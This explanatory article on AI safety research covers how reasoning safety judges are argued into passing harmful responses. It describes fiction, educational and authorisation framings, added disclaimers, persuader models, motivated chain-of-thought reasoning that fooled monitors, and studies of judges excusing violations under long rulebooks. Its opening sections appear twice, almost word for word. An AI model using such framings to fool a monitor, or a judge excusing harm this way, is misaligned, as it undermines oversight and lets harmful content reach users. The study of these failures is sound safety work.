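# How reasoning safety judges are argued into accepting harmful responses

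## What a reasoning safety judge does and how it can be argued into a mistake

A safety judge is a language model that reads what another language model has written and decides whether it breaks a set of written rules. AI developers use such judges because their systems produce far more text than people could check. Some judges return only a label or a number, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

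Reasoning judges, like people, are prone to accepting a response after identifying what is harmful in it, because they find a reason to excuse the harm. The reason is often a framing, which is a claim that the response is fictional, educational or authorised.

### One judgement, step by step

A judge bases its verdict on the user's request, the response, and the safety rules. Suppose the rules for a school's homework assistant forbid giving pupils steps for getting around the school's web filter, but allow general explanations of how filters work. A pupil asks which settings to change to reach a blocked games site. The assistant replies with "a short story for your drama class", in which a girl called Mia changes four settings on her school laptop, one after another, and reaches the site.

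The judge starts with the request, which asks for a way past the filter. It then finds the rule that applies and the exception for general explanations. It identifies four instructions in the response that would work on any laptop in the school. The exception doesn't cover them because they are specific steps, and the request didn't mention a drama class either. The judge therefore rules the response unsafe.

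The same judge could instead have reasoned that the response is fiction, that characters in fiction do things they shouldn't, and that Mia's story explains how a filter works, which the rules allow. It would then have labelled the response safe. Nearly every sentence of that reasoning is defensible on its own, but the response still contains the four instructions. Passing a harmful response as safe is a miss. The opposite error, such as labelling a plain description of web filters unsafe, is a false alarm. If the judge condemned the four instructions when they stood alone but passed them once Mia was added, that would be a flip, meaning a change of verdict on the same harmful content.

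A classifier gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tests one called Jev, a commercial judge that takes a request, a response and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. Jev returns a probability $p$ that the answer is yes. Its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and a developer can send low-confidence cases to a stronger judge. For the school story, such a judge might return 0.6, and nobody could tell from that number whether the drama class had lowered it.

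People can read a reasoning judge's written reasoning, but that reasoning can also be influenced. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so the verdict depends partly on the reasoning already written. Once the judge has written "this is a drama exercise", it is more likely to finish with "safe". The reasoning can also depend on the verdict. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that a model's written reasoning is sometimes a rationalisation after the fact. Motivated reasoning works towards a conclusion already chosen, stressing whatever supports it and playing down the rest. A reader who sees only the finished paragraph may find it hard to tell whether the excuse led to the verdict or was written to justify it.

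### Three uses for a verdict

Developers place judges between a model and its users as filters. A judge built for this job is usually called a guard, and Llama Guard is a widely known family of them. Researchers also use judges to score evaluations. They send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get past its safety training (a "jailbreak"), and a judge counts how often the model complied. The resulting percentage depends a good deal on the judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same 600 responses to eight judges, one of them a simple keyword matcher, and all eight agreed on only 55.5 percent of the responses. Which model ranked safest also depended on the judge.

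The remaining use is training, where the verdict becomes a reward, a number that reinforcement learning pushes the trained model to raise. Several experiments on judges use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only a response's score relative to others from the same prompt matters. So if every response in a group is harmful and the judge accepts the excuse in only one of them, training makes that response more likely.

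A miss, where the judge accepts a harmful response, does more damage in training than elsewhere. In a filter, a miss lets one harmful response reach one user, and in an evaluation it shifts a percentage slightly. In training, the model is rewarded for the harmful response and produces more like it, and if the judge passes those too, the model is rewarded again. False alarms also do damage, since a model that loses reward for harmless answers learns to refuse too much. But the penalty makes such answers rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to repeat the error.

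Reward hacking means raising a judge's score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to. If it happens to produce a bad response that the judge scores highly, training makes similar responses more likely. Before training any model against Jev, Lee and colleagues checked whether it tended to pass harmful responses or flag harmless ones. On one set of responses that people had labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. When a judge with this pattern makes a confident error during training, it rewards a harmful response. The judge's own scores can't show which harmful responses it missed, so Lee and colleagues also scored the responses with reference judges, which they used only for measurement and not for reward.

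### What earlier judges saw

In 2022 Anthropic used a model instead of people to rate harmlessness in one training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave the judging model a prompt, two responses and one of about ten written principles, and had it pick the better response. The judge could write out its reasoning before choosing. Bai and colleagues used its choices to train a second model, the preference model, which provided the reward for the model being trained.

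A principle along the lines of "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to work out what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected to exactly this discretion. Their grader, built at OpenAI, saw the prompt, the response and a detailed description of the rules, and could answer only yes or no. Each question was narrow: whether the response contains an apology, say, or whether it criticises the user. Mu and colleagues turned the probability of a yes into a feature $\phi_i$, gave it a weight $w_i$, and added the weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

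$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ the response. The grader writes no reasoning, so it has little opportunity to develop an excuse, but someone has to think of every relevant question in advance. The largest grader model tested matched the researchers' own labels 93.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 43.8 percent for the smallest.

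OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Melody Guan and colleagues, 2024) taught a model the text of the safety rules so that it could reason about them before answering. A judge with access to the same rules filtered the examples for an initial round of training and later supplied reward during reinforcement learning. Each example consisted of a prompt, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) and the answer.

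According to BlueDot Impact, this judge saw the trained model's reasoning when it filtered examples. During reinforcement learning, it saw only the prompt and the final answer. Hiding the reasoning was meant to avoid teaching the model to conceal it, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may stop writing it down and still carry it out. It also kept the model from using its reasoning to persuade the judge. The judge lacked that protection during filtering, when a persuasive chain of thought could in principle have helped a poor example through.

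Guards that reason came next. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) criticized existing guards for returning a label with no explanation and performing poorly on new kinds of harm. Their guard receives the user's prompt and the response, writes out its reasoning in steps, and then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *RSafe* (2025) describes a similar guard that also receives the safety rules.

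Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on example reasoning for about 127,000 cases. GPT-4o wrote this reasoning after seeing the prompt, the response and the correct labels, so the guard learned from explanations written to fit a known answer. The labels came from labelled datasets, so the guard wasn't being trained to defend wrong answers. But it did learn what a justification looks like, and a justification for the wrong label can look much the same. Liu and colleagues then had the partly trained guard judge the same case several times, and found enough cases with both right and wrong verdicts to build the next training stage on them. For those cases, at least, the guard could produce reasoning for either verdict. Whether written reasoning makes a guard more accurate overall is a separate question.

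### Where an excuse gets in

If judges ignored all talk of stories, lessons and permissions to avoid these mistakes, they would raise a great many false alarms, because novelists write about crime and teachers explain how fraud works so that pupils can spot it. Mu and colleagues built such cases into their rules. For example, when a user asks a model to classify a piece of hateful text, the right response can be to comply, because the user isn't asking for any new hateful text.

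A judge can often assess fiction by removing the story and checking whether what remains would still help someone do harm. A story that includes Mia's four settings fails this test, while one in which she gets past the filter "after an hour of fiddling" passes. Claims of authorised work are harder to judge. If the school's network administrator asks for the same four settings in order to block them, the harmless response and the harmful one may be identical. The difference is who is asking, which a judge that sees only the request and the response cannot check. It has to either trust the claim or reject it, and either policy will sometimes be wrong.

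## What a reasoning safety judge does and how it can be argued into a mistake

A safety judge is a language model that decides whether another language model's output breaks a set of written rules. AI developers use such judges because their systems produce far more text than people could check. Some judges return only a label or a number, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict.

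Reasoning judges, like people, are prone to the mistake of noticing what is harmful in a response but accepting it anyway because they find a reason to excuse it. The reason is often a framing, meaning a claim that the response is fictional, educational or authorised.

### One judgement, step by step

A judge reads the user's request, the response, and the safety rules. Suppose a school runs a homework assistant. Its rules forbid giving pupils steps to get around the school's web filter, but allow general explanations of how filters work. A pupil asks which settings to change to reach a blocked games site. The assistant replies with "a short story for your drama class", in which a girl called Mia changes four settings on her school laptop, one after another, and reaches the site.

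The judge first reads the request for a way past the filter, then finds the rule that applies and its exception for general explanations. It identifies four instructions in the response that would work on any laptop in the school. The exception doesn't cover them because they are specific steps. The request also didn't mention a drama class. The judge rules the response unsafe.

The same judge could instead have written that the response is fiction, that characters in fiction do things they shouldn't, and that the rules allow explanations of how filters work, which Mia's story provides. It could then have concluded that the response is safe. Nearly every sentence of that reasoning is defensible on its own, but the response still contains the four instructions. Passing a harmful response as safe is a miss. The opposite error is a false alarm, such as labelling a plain description of web filters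 unsafe. It would be a flip if the judge condemned the four instructions on their own but passed them once Mia was added, because the verdict would change while the harmful content stayed the same.

A classifier judges a response without writing a paragraph of reasoning. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested a commercial classifier called Jev. It takes a request, a response and one yes-or-no question, such as whether the response meaningfully helps someone cause harm, and returns a probability $p$ that the answer is yes. Its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and a developer can send low-confidence cases to a stronger judge. For the school story, such a classifier might return 0.6, and nobody could tell from the number whether the drama class had lowered it.

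People can read a reasoning judge's written reasoning, but they can also influence it. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so the verdict depends partly on the reasoning already written. If that reasoning includes "this is a drama exercise", the judge is more likely to finish with "safe". The verdict can also shape the reasoning. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, warns that a model's written reasoning is sometimes a rationalisation after the fact. Motivated reasoning works towards a conclusion already chosen, stressing whatever supports it and playing down the rest. Someone who reads only the finished reasoning may find it hard to tell whether the excuse led to the verdict or the verdict came first.

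### Three uses for a verdict

Developers place judges between a model and its users as filters. Judges built for this job, such as the well-known Llama Guard family, are called guards. Researchers also use judges to score evaluations. They send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get past its safety training (a "jailbreak"), and use a judge to count how often the model complied. The resulting percentage depends a good deal on the judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the same 600 responses to eight judges, one of them a simple keyword matcher, and all eight agreed on only 55.5 percent. The judges also differed on which model was safest.

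The remaining use is training, where the verdict becomes a reward, a number that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise. Several experiments on judges use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a response's score matters only relative to the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. So if every response in a group is harmful and the judge accepts the excuse in only one of them, training makes that one more likely.

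A miss therefore does more harm in training than elsewhere. A miss by a filter lets one harmful response reach one user, and a miss in an evaluation shifts a percentage slightly. In training, a miss rewards the model for the harmful response, so the model produces more like it and is rewarded again if the judge passes those too. False alarms also do damage, since a model that loses reward for harmless answers learns to refuse too much. But the penalty makes such answers rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to repeat the error.

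Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its judge's score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this. If it happens to produce a response that the judge wrongly accepts, training reinforces that response. Before training any model against Jev, Lee and colleagues checked whether it tended to accept harmful responses or flag harmless ones. On one set of responses labelled by people, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. All of its confident errors on that set would therefore reward a model for harmful responses. Because the judge that gives the reward can't reveal its own misses, Lee and colleagues also scored the responses with reference judges, whose scores were used only for measurement.

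### What earlier judges saw

In 2022, Anthropic replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's ratings in one training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave the judging model a prompt, two responses and one of about ten written principles, and had it pick the better response. The judge could write out its reasoning before choosing. Bai and colleagues used its choices to train a second model, the preference model, which then provided the reward for the model being trained.

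A principle along the lines of "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to work out what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected to exactly this discretion. Their grader at OpenAI saw the prompt, the response and a detailed description of the rules, and could answer only yes or no. Each question was narrow: whether the response contains an apology, say, or whether it criticises the user. Mu and colleagues turned the probability of a yes into a feature $\phi_i$, gave it a weight $w_i$, and added the weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

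$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ the response. The grader writes no reasoning, which leaves little room for an excuse to develop, but someone has to think of every relevant question in advance. Agreement with the researchers' own labels averaged 93.6 percent for the largest grader they tried and 43.8 percent for the smallest.

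OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) taught a model the text of its safety rules so that it could reason about them before answering. A judge with access to the same rules filtered the examples for an initial round of training. Each example contained a prompt, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) and the answer. The judge later supplied reward during reinforcement learning.

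According to BlueDot Impact, this judge saw the trained model's reasoning when it filtered examples, but during reinforcement learning it saw only the prompt and the final answer. Hiding the reasoning was meant to avoid teaching the model to conceal its thoughts, since a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may stop writing it down and carry it out anyway. It also kept the model from using its reasoning to persuade the judge. The filtering stage lacked that protection, so a persuasive chain of thought could in principle have helped a poor example through.

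Later guards reason before giving a label. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) criticized existing guards for giving labels without explanation and handling new kinds of harm poorly. Their guard takes the user's prompt and the response as input, writes out its reasoning in steps, and then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *RSafe* (2025) describes a similar guard that also takes the safety rules as input.

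Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for about 127,000 cases. GPT-4o saw the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and filled in the steps between. The labels came from existing datasets, so this hardly trained the guard to defend wrong verdicts. But the examples still teach a guard what a justification looks like, and a justification for the wrong label can look much the same. In the next stage, Liu and colleagues had the partly trained guard judge each case several times, and collected the cases it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For those cases, at least, the guard could produce reasoning for either verdict. This doesn't show whether written reasoning makes a guard more accurate overall.

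### Where an excuse gets in

If judges ignored all talk of stories, lessons and permissions to avoid being misled, they would raise a great many false alarms. Novelists write about crime, and teachers explain how fraud works so that pupils can spot it. Mu and colleagues built such cases into their rules. For example, when a user asks a model to classify a piece of hateful text, the right response can be to comply, because the user isn't asking for new hateful text.

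A judge can often assess fiction by ignoring the story and checking whether what remains would help someone do harm. Mia's four settings fail this test, while a story that says only that she got past the filter "after an hour of fiddling" passes. Authorised work is harder to judge. If the school's network administrator asks for the same four settings in order to block them, the harmless response may be word for word the same as the harmful one. The difference is who is asking, which a judge that sees only the request and the response cannot check. It has to accept or reject the claim without evidence, and either choice will sometimes be wrong.

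So judges have to weigh context, and an excuse can reach them by four routes. In one, the judge finds the excuse itself, in its own reading of the rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that told a parent melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given the full set of rules, which included that one. Reading one rule in light of others is sometimes right, and courts do it routinely, but they have statutes and hierarchies of law to settle conflicts openly, whereas a judge model settles them somewhere in its reasoning. Liao and colleagues caution against using such judges to give rewards before anyone has measured the effect.

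Some arguments for a wrong verdict come from the rules the judge applies. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports a search for inconsistencies among 405 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Manual checking confirmed five, including one about fictional portrayals. When two rules conflict over fiction, a judge can reach either verdict and cite a rule for it.

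An excuse can also appear in the response, as the drama class did. To isolate the effect of such excuses, Zhou and colleagues added a fixed sentence or two before or after a response, such as a preface about an accredited university course. They left the response itself unchanged, so any change in verdict is the judge's error. Adding these sentences requires neither access to the judge nor technical skill.

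If the judge also reads the trained model's chain of thought, the excuse can appear there, before the response begins. The homework assistant might write that the pupil is surely preparing a play and that the teacher would want realistic detail. Neither is known to be true, but both read like established facts. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a case where reinforcement learning produced motivated reasoning that fooled the models monitoring it.

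The last route is available only if someone can reply to the judge. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a judge gives a first verdict with its rationale, and a second model, the persuader, tries to change it. The persuader sees the judge's instructions, the item under judgement and the whole exchange so far before writing each message, so it can respond to the judge's latest reason. It would have much less to argue against if the judge returned only a label, and it would have no chance to reply to a filter that reads each response only once.

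## A judge that excuses under a full rulebook what it condemns under one rule

The melatonin case, in which Claude Haiku 5.5 excused a response once it had more rules, comes from a larger experiment by Liao and colleagues at Princeton. They measured how often judges given a long list of rules clear a response that they condemn when given only one of those rules.

### One rule at a time, then all of them

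Liao and colleagues reduced OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 one-line rules, ranging from "Be warm" to "Do not encourage self-harm". The Model Spec ranks its rules, but the main experiment left the ranking out. Six models judged 500 scenarios, each an exchange between a user and a model. The scenarios came in equal parts from real ChatGPT conversations, a catalogue of strange model behaviour, and a set that other researchers wrote to stress-test model specifications.

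Each judge said whether the response broke any rule in the list, answering yes (scored 1), no (0) or unsure (½). In separate calls, it answered the same question about each rule alone. Breaking one rule is enough to break the set, so the verdict on the full list should equal the highest of the separate verdicts. A judge is inconsistent on a scenario $s$ when

$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

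where $C$ is the list, $c_i$ is one rule in it, and $Y$ is the verdict. Liao and colleagues made every call five times and averaged the results. They also drew random lists of different sizes. With two rules, judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios, and with all 57 on 40 to 80 percent.

The rate of inconsistent verdicts also depended on the prompt. The plain prompt only asked for a verdict, a second told the judge to go through the rules one by one first, and a third made it record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with an inconsistent verdict under all 57 rules.

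| Judge | Plain prompt | Told to check each rule | Made to record each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 |

Liao and colleagues report that the inconsistency "almost always" came from greater leniency under the full list, though they give no exact share. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly on 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, and nearly all of those shifts were towards leniency.

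These rates overstate the danger. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation 2 percent of the time when it checks a rule alone. Across 57 rules, it would wrongly flag about 68 percent of good responses at least once. Liao and colleagues ruled out random error as the main cause by taking the majority verdict over five calls, which hardly changed the rates. But a majority vote can't correct a judge that is always too strict about a rule in isolation. Such strictness seems likely for rules such as "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational", where many of the largest shifts occurred.

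Liao and colleagues also made a narrower count that is more relevant to safety. They restored the Model Spec's ranking and looked at its 20 highest rules, which no user or developer can override. They counted a verdict as inconsistent if it missed a violation of one of those rules, or found a violation that no separate verdict supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20 percent of scenarios, even though few scenarios tested the most serious rules.

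With the full rulebook, the judges were already more lenient on the individual rule before they added up their results. When they had to record 57 verdicts, their overall verdict almost always agreed with those verdicts, so they weren't losing violations when they added them up.

### Three ways to clear a response

The melatonin response gave a dose range for a ten-year-old and said what the writer would do in the parent's place. Given only the rule against regulated advice, Haiku classified the response as medical advice because it combined dose figures with a personal recommendation. Given all 57 rules, Haiku identified the same two features and again considered whether they amounted to medical advice. But it then checked whether the dose was accurate, which the rule doesn't require, and judged it reasonable. It reduced the violation to "maybe a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer"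 and excused the response.

Under the full list of rules, GPT-OSS-120B excused a response because it saw the advice as promoting safety. A passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" had asked whether to take the wheel from a husband who was much drunker, and the response said, in capitals, to switch seats immediately. Under the single rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, the judge reasoned that the passenger might be over the limit too, so the response was encouraging drunk driving. Under the full list, its published reasoning on that rule was "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating." The rule has no exception for the lesser of two crimes, though this reasoning has some merit because the less drunk driver may well be the safer one. Advice to stop the car and call for help would not have broken the rule.

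In another case, a developer asked how to build an anonymous lending app while avoiding securities regulations and identity checks. The response opened with a disclaimer and then explained how to do it. When Gemma-4-31B was given only the rule on illicit behaviour, it called this a guide to evading regulation. When given the full list of rules, it read into the same rule a limit that the text does not contain. It reasoned that most safety guidelines forbid only explicit instructions for a specific crime, such as laundering money through a particular bank, and that the response described general software design.

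### Loopholes or lapses of attention

Gemma discussed the right rule at length and found a loophole in it. The driving case looks more like a lapse, because a few words replaced several paragraphs of reasoning. Olmo-3-32B gave a clearer example of a lapse when it judged an answer that described how people had prepared poisons that were once hard to detect. The answer included a disclaimer about educational purposes. With one rule, Olmo discussed the disclaimer for several paragraphs and concluded that the methods were still hazardous. With 57 rules, it accepted the disclaimer in a sentence or two, then spent a full paragraph on whether the answer should have used LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics.

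Sometimes a judge given the full list uses one rule to excuse a response under another. In one case, a user wanted to hit an aircraft with a laser pointer for a class project, and the response warned that this was illegal but also explained how to aim. While considering the rule against hazardous information, GPT-OSS-120B, which had the full list, wrote at one point that such help was disallowed. It then decided that the response didn't break the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour because it was full of warnings, and used that conclusion to clear the response under the hazardous information rule as well.

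These transcripts can't show how common each kind of failure is, because Liao and colleagues chose them to illustrate flips and a judge may write its reasoning after settling on a verdict. Changing the list of rules would be a better test. If lapses cause the flips, adding irrelevant rules or changing the order should cause them too. If loopholes cause the flips, they should depend on which other rules are present. "Assume best intentions" and "No topic is off limits", both in the list, would be likely loopholes. The random lists could support that comparison, but Liao and colleagues don't report one.

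In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested whether reordering criteria or adding irrelevant ones changes a judge's scores. The judges scored answers to scientific questions against lists of quality criteria, not safety rules. With the criteria shuffled, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores on only 26 percent of answers. With criteria added from unrelated conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores on only 20 percent. Repeating an evaluation unchanged gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation can't explain these changes. An irrelevant criterion contains no argument for changing a score, so the results point to distraction.

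Distraction alone should produce errors in both directions, and in that experiment it did. In one published example, one score rose from 3 to 4 while another score for the same answer fell from 3 to 2. The Princeton flips were nearly all lenient, but distraction could still explain them if judges default to "no violation" for rules they have barely considered. That default would be sensible with 57 rules, most of them irrelevant to the response.

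Judges can also neglect a rule's wording for reasons other than length. In a test from *LPG* (2026), researchers took responses that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to apply custom rules, did so in only 36 percent. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the criteria for medical conversations. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8 percent of responses written by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by Llama. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain figures that low. In both tests, the judge seems to have relied more on its own sense of a good response than on the text it was given.

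Another explanation is the halo effect, in which people who form a good impression of someone tend to rate them highly on everything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason to have models judge criteria separately. A judge may excuse the one rule a response breaks because the response is accurate, warm and well organised. Researchers could test this by adding rules that the response plainly satisfies and checking whether the judge becomes more lenient, then adding rules it plainly breaks and checking whether the judge becomes stricter.

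Liao and colleagues blame both the judges' reasoning and the way the rules were written, because changing either one reduced inconsistency. Their explanation seems right, though it doesn't establish how much of the reasoning problem is inattention.

### The single-rule verdict can be wrong too

The Princeton scenarios have no correct labels, so they can't be used to confirm that the verdict under one rule is right and the lenient verdict under the full rulebook is wrong. Even in the driving case, GPT-OSS-120B supported its stricter verdict by quoting a sentence that isn't in the rule, a ban on advice to drive while impaired.

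*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 conversations with safety rules and labels which rules each conversation breaks. Three models voted on each label, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels they checked. At the easiest level, a judge gets about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The score reflects how often the set of rules a judge marks as broken is close to the labelled set.

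When the rules had exceptions and conditions, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 12.1 percent when it read them all together and 64.7 percent when it judged them one at a time. Part of that gain came from the one-at-a-time version also picking out the other rules relevant to each decision. GPT-5.5 improved from 56.8 to 69.9 percent with the same kind of rules. But when the rules were independent, judging them one at a time lowered its score from 70.7 to 64.5 percent. Judging rules one at a time helps most when the rules interact and the judge is weak, and it can hurt a strong judge that handles a simple list well.

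Zhang and colleagues also found that when rules had exceptions, judges often relied on one phrase that resembled the condition for an exception and missed the context that ruled it out. The judges could then wrongly waive the rule that the conversation had broken. Because the excuse comes from the rules themselves, it is hard to spot in the judge's reasoning. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.5 points when rules had exceptions, but made little difference when the rules were independent.

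### Prompts, training and clearer rules

Under the plain prompt, Gemma usually examined only the rules it found suspicious, and Muse-Glimmer seemed to pick rules at random. Requiring a verdict on every rule made only three of the six judges more consistent. It cut GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency by more than 15 percentage points, left Gemma's unchanged, and significantly increased Haiku's and Muse-Glimmer's. If skipped rules were the whole problem, this prompt should have helped all six. A judge can evidently give 57 verdicts without considering each rule as carefully as it would if that rule were the only one.

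Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma when its verdict on the full list matched the verdict implied by its separate judgements on single rules. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9 to 37.5 percent. The trained judge changed 36.4 percent of its full-list verdicts but only 3.7 percent of its single-rule verdicts. Its reasoning about the full list grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

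The same method also made the smaller Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but it then found a violation in almost every response. With 57 rules, at least one separate verdict is likely to be "yes", so a judge can become consistent by condemning nearly everything. Such a judge would raise constant false alarms if used as a filter. The Peking University and Tencent researchers, who also trained judges to match their own separate verdicts, saw a milder version of the problem. One of their judges became more consistent on medical conversations but agreed less often with GPT-4.1, their outside reference. Training for consistency therefore requires correct labels as well.

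A judge can stay accurate with a long list of rules if it is trained to handle one. The larger guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) reached 88.4 percent accuracy with 51 to 100 rules, and identified the exact set of broken rules 77.2 percent of the time.

Rewriting the rules can make a judge more consistent without changing the judge itself. Liao and colleagues built RuleForge, in which one model rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for scenarios that still divide a panel of judges. The panel was Gemma, prompted to interpret the rules in twelve different ways. Two of the resulting lists made Gemma consistent on 17.8 and 21.4 percent of scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and made it inconsistent on only 4.0 percent where it had been consistent.

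Both lists gained rules about which rules take priority. In one, 17 safety and legal rules override everything else, while in the other, the user's explicit instructions come first and those 17 rules second. A judge could apply the second list consistently and still pass a harmful response because the user had asked for it. Liao and colleagues consider both lists valid readings of the unranked rules, but say that people should check the output and choose the ranking. That check is essential because a system that rewards agreement does not favor the safer ranking.

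A ranking doesn't help every judge either. When Liao and colleagues restored the Model Spec's own ranking, inconsistency fell for Gemma, GPT-OSS-120B and Luna, rose for Haiku and Muse-Glimmer, and didn't change significantly for Olmo.

### Shorter rules with examples

Another approach is to give a model a few simple rules and show how they apply. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer requests, not on judges. It builds on OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Three open models answered harmful requests with no safety instructions, with a long safety code to reason over, or with a simple code and example cases. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded when they used misrepresentation to persuade the model.

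| Model | No safety instructions | Detailed code | Simple code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Cases worked better than the detailed code for all three models. But Llama-3-8B was far safer with no instructions, so the cases only partly reversed the loss of safety that reasoning caused. Deepthought-8B, the only one of the three built to reason, benefited from both kinds of instruction. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long code makes a model focus on the hazards it lists and overlook others. The code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests, perhaps because an innocent word such as "eliminate", in a question about cutting jobs, resembled something on the list. The comparison changed both the length of the code and the presence of cases, so it can't show which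 mattered more.

Jin and colleagues then trained models to reason from cases, using reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. A model lost reward for complying, gained reward for refusing with reasons, and got nothing for a bare refusal. The same jailbreak's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 19.4 to 8.1 percent, and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before. Cases might help a judge in the same way, particularly when it has to decide whether a disclaimer makes a difference, but this experiment didn't test a judge.

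More detailed rules can also help if the model doesn't have to consider them all at once. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system that breaks safety rules into separate conditions, has a model decide whether each one holds, and combines the answers using formal logic. Moving from a minimal set of conditions to a detailed one cut unsafe compliance from 2.0 to 0.5 percent and needless refusals from 16.4 to 14.4 percent. An even more detailed set didn't improve results further. The detailed version took about 30 seconds per example, which is slow for a filter that has to check every response before a user sees it.

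## Educational claims and token refusals placed around a harmful answer

The judges in the Princeton experiment produced their own excuses while reading the rules. Sentences added to a response can also supply an excuse, and Zhou and colleagues measured how often that works. They used 600 responses, half harmful answers and half refusals, from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of jailbreak attempts. Four older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, generated the responses. Eight judges scored each response with and without the added sentences.

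Six of the nine texts are meant to make harmful answers sound safe. Two of these make a claim. The educational claim presents the material as intended for a university course and an authorised training exercise, while the token refusal declines to help, then continues as if speaking hypothetically. The other four only change the tone, with a disclaimer, a reflection on ethics, a mock passage of safety reasoning or a moralising ending. The remaining three texts accompany refusals and are meant to make them sound dangerous.

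### Counting flips

Only a verdict that the judge first got right can count as a flip. For harmful answers, the flip rate is

$$P(\text{judged safe with the added text} \mid \text{harmful, and judged unsafe without it})$$

so answers that the judge misses anyway don't enter into it. A byte-by-byte check confirmed that all 2,700 altered responses still contained the original in full, so every flip is an error. If a model had rewritten the answers instead, a critic could say that the rewriting took out some of the harm.

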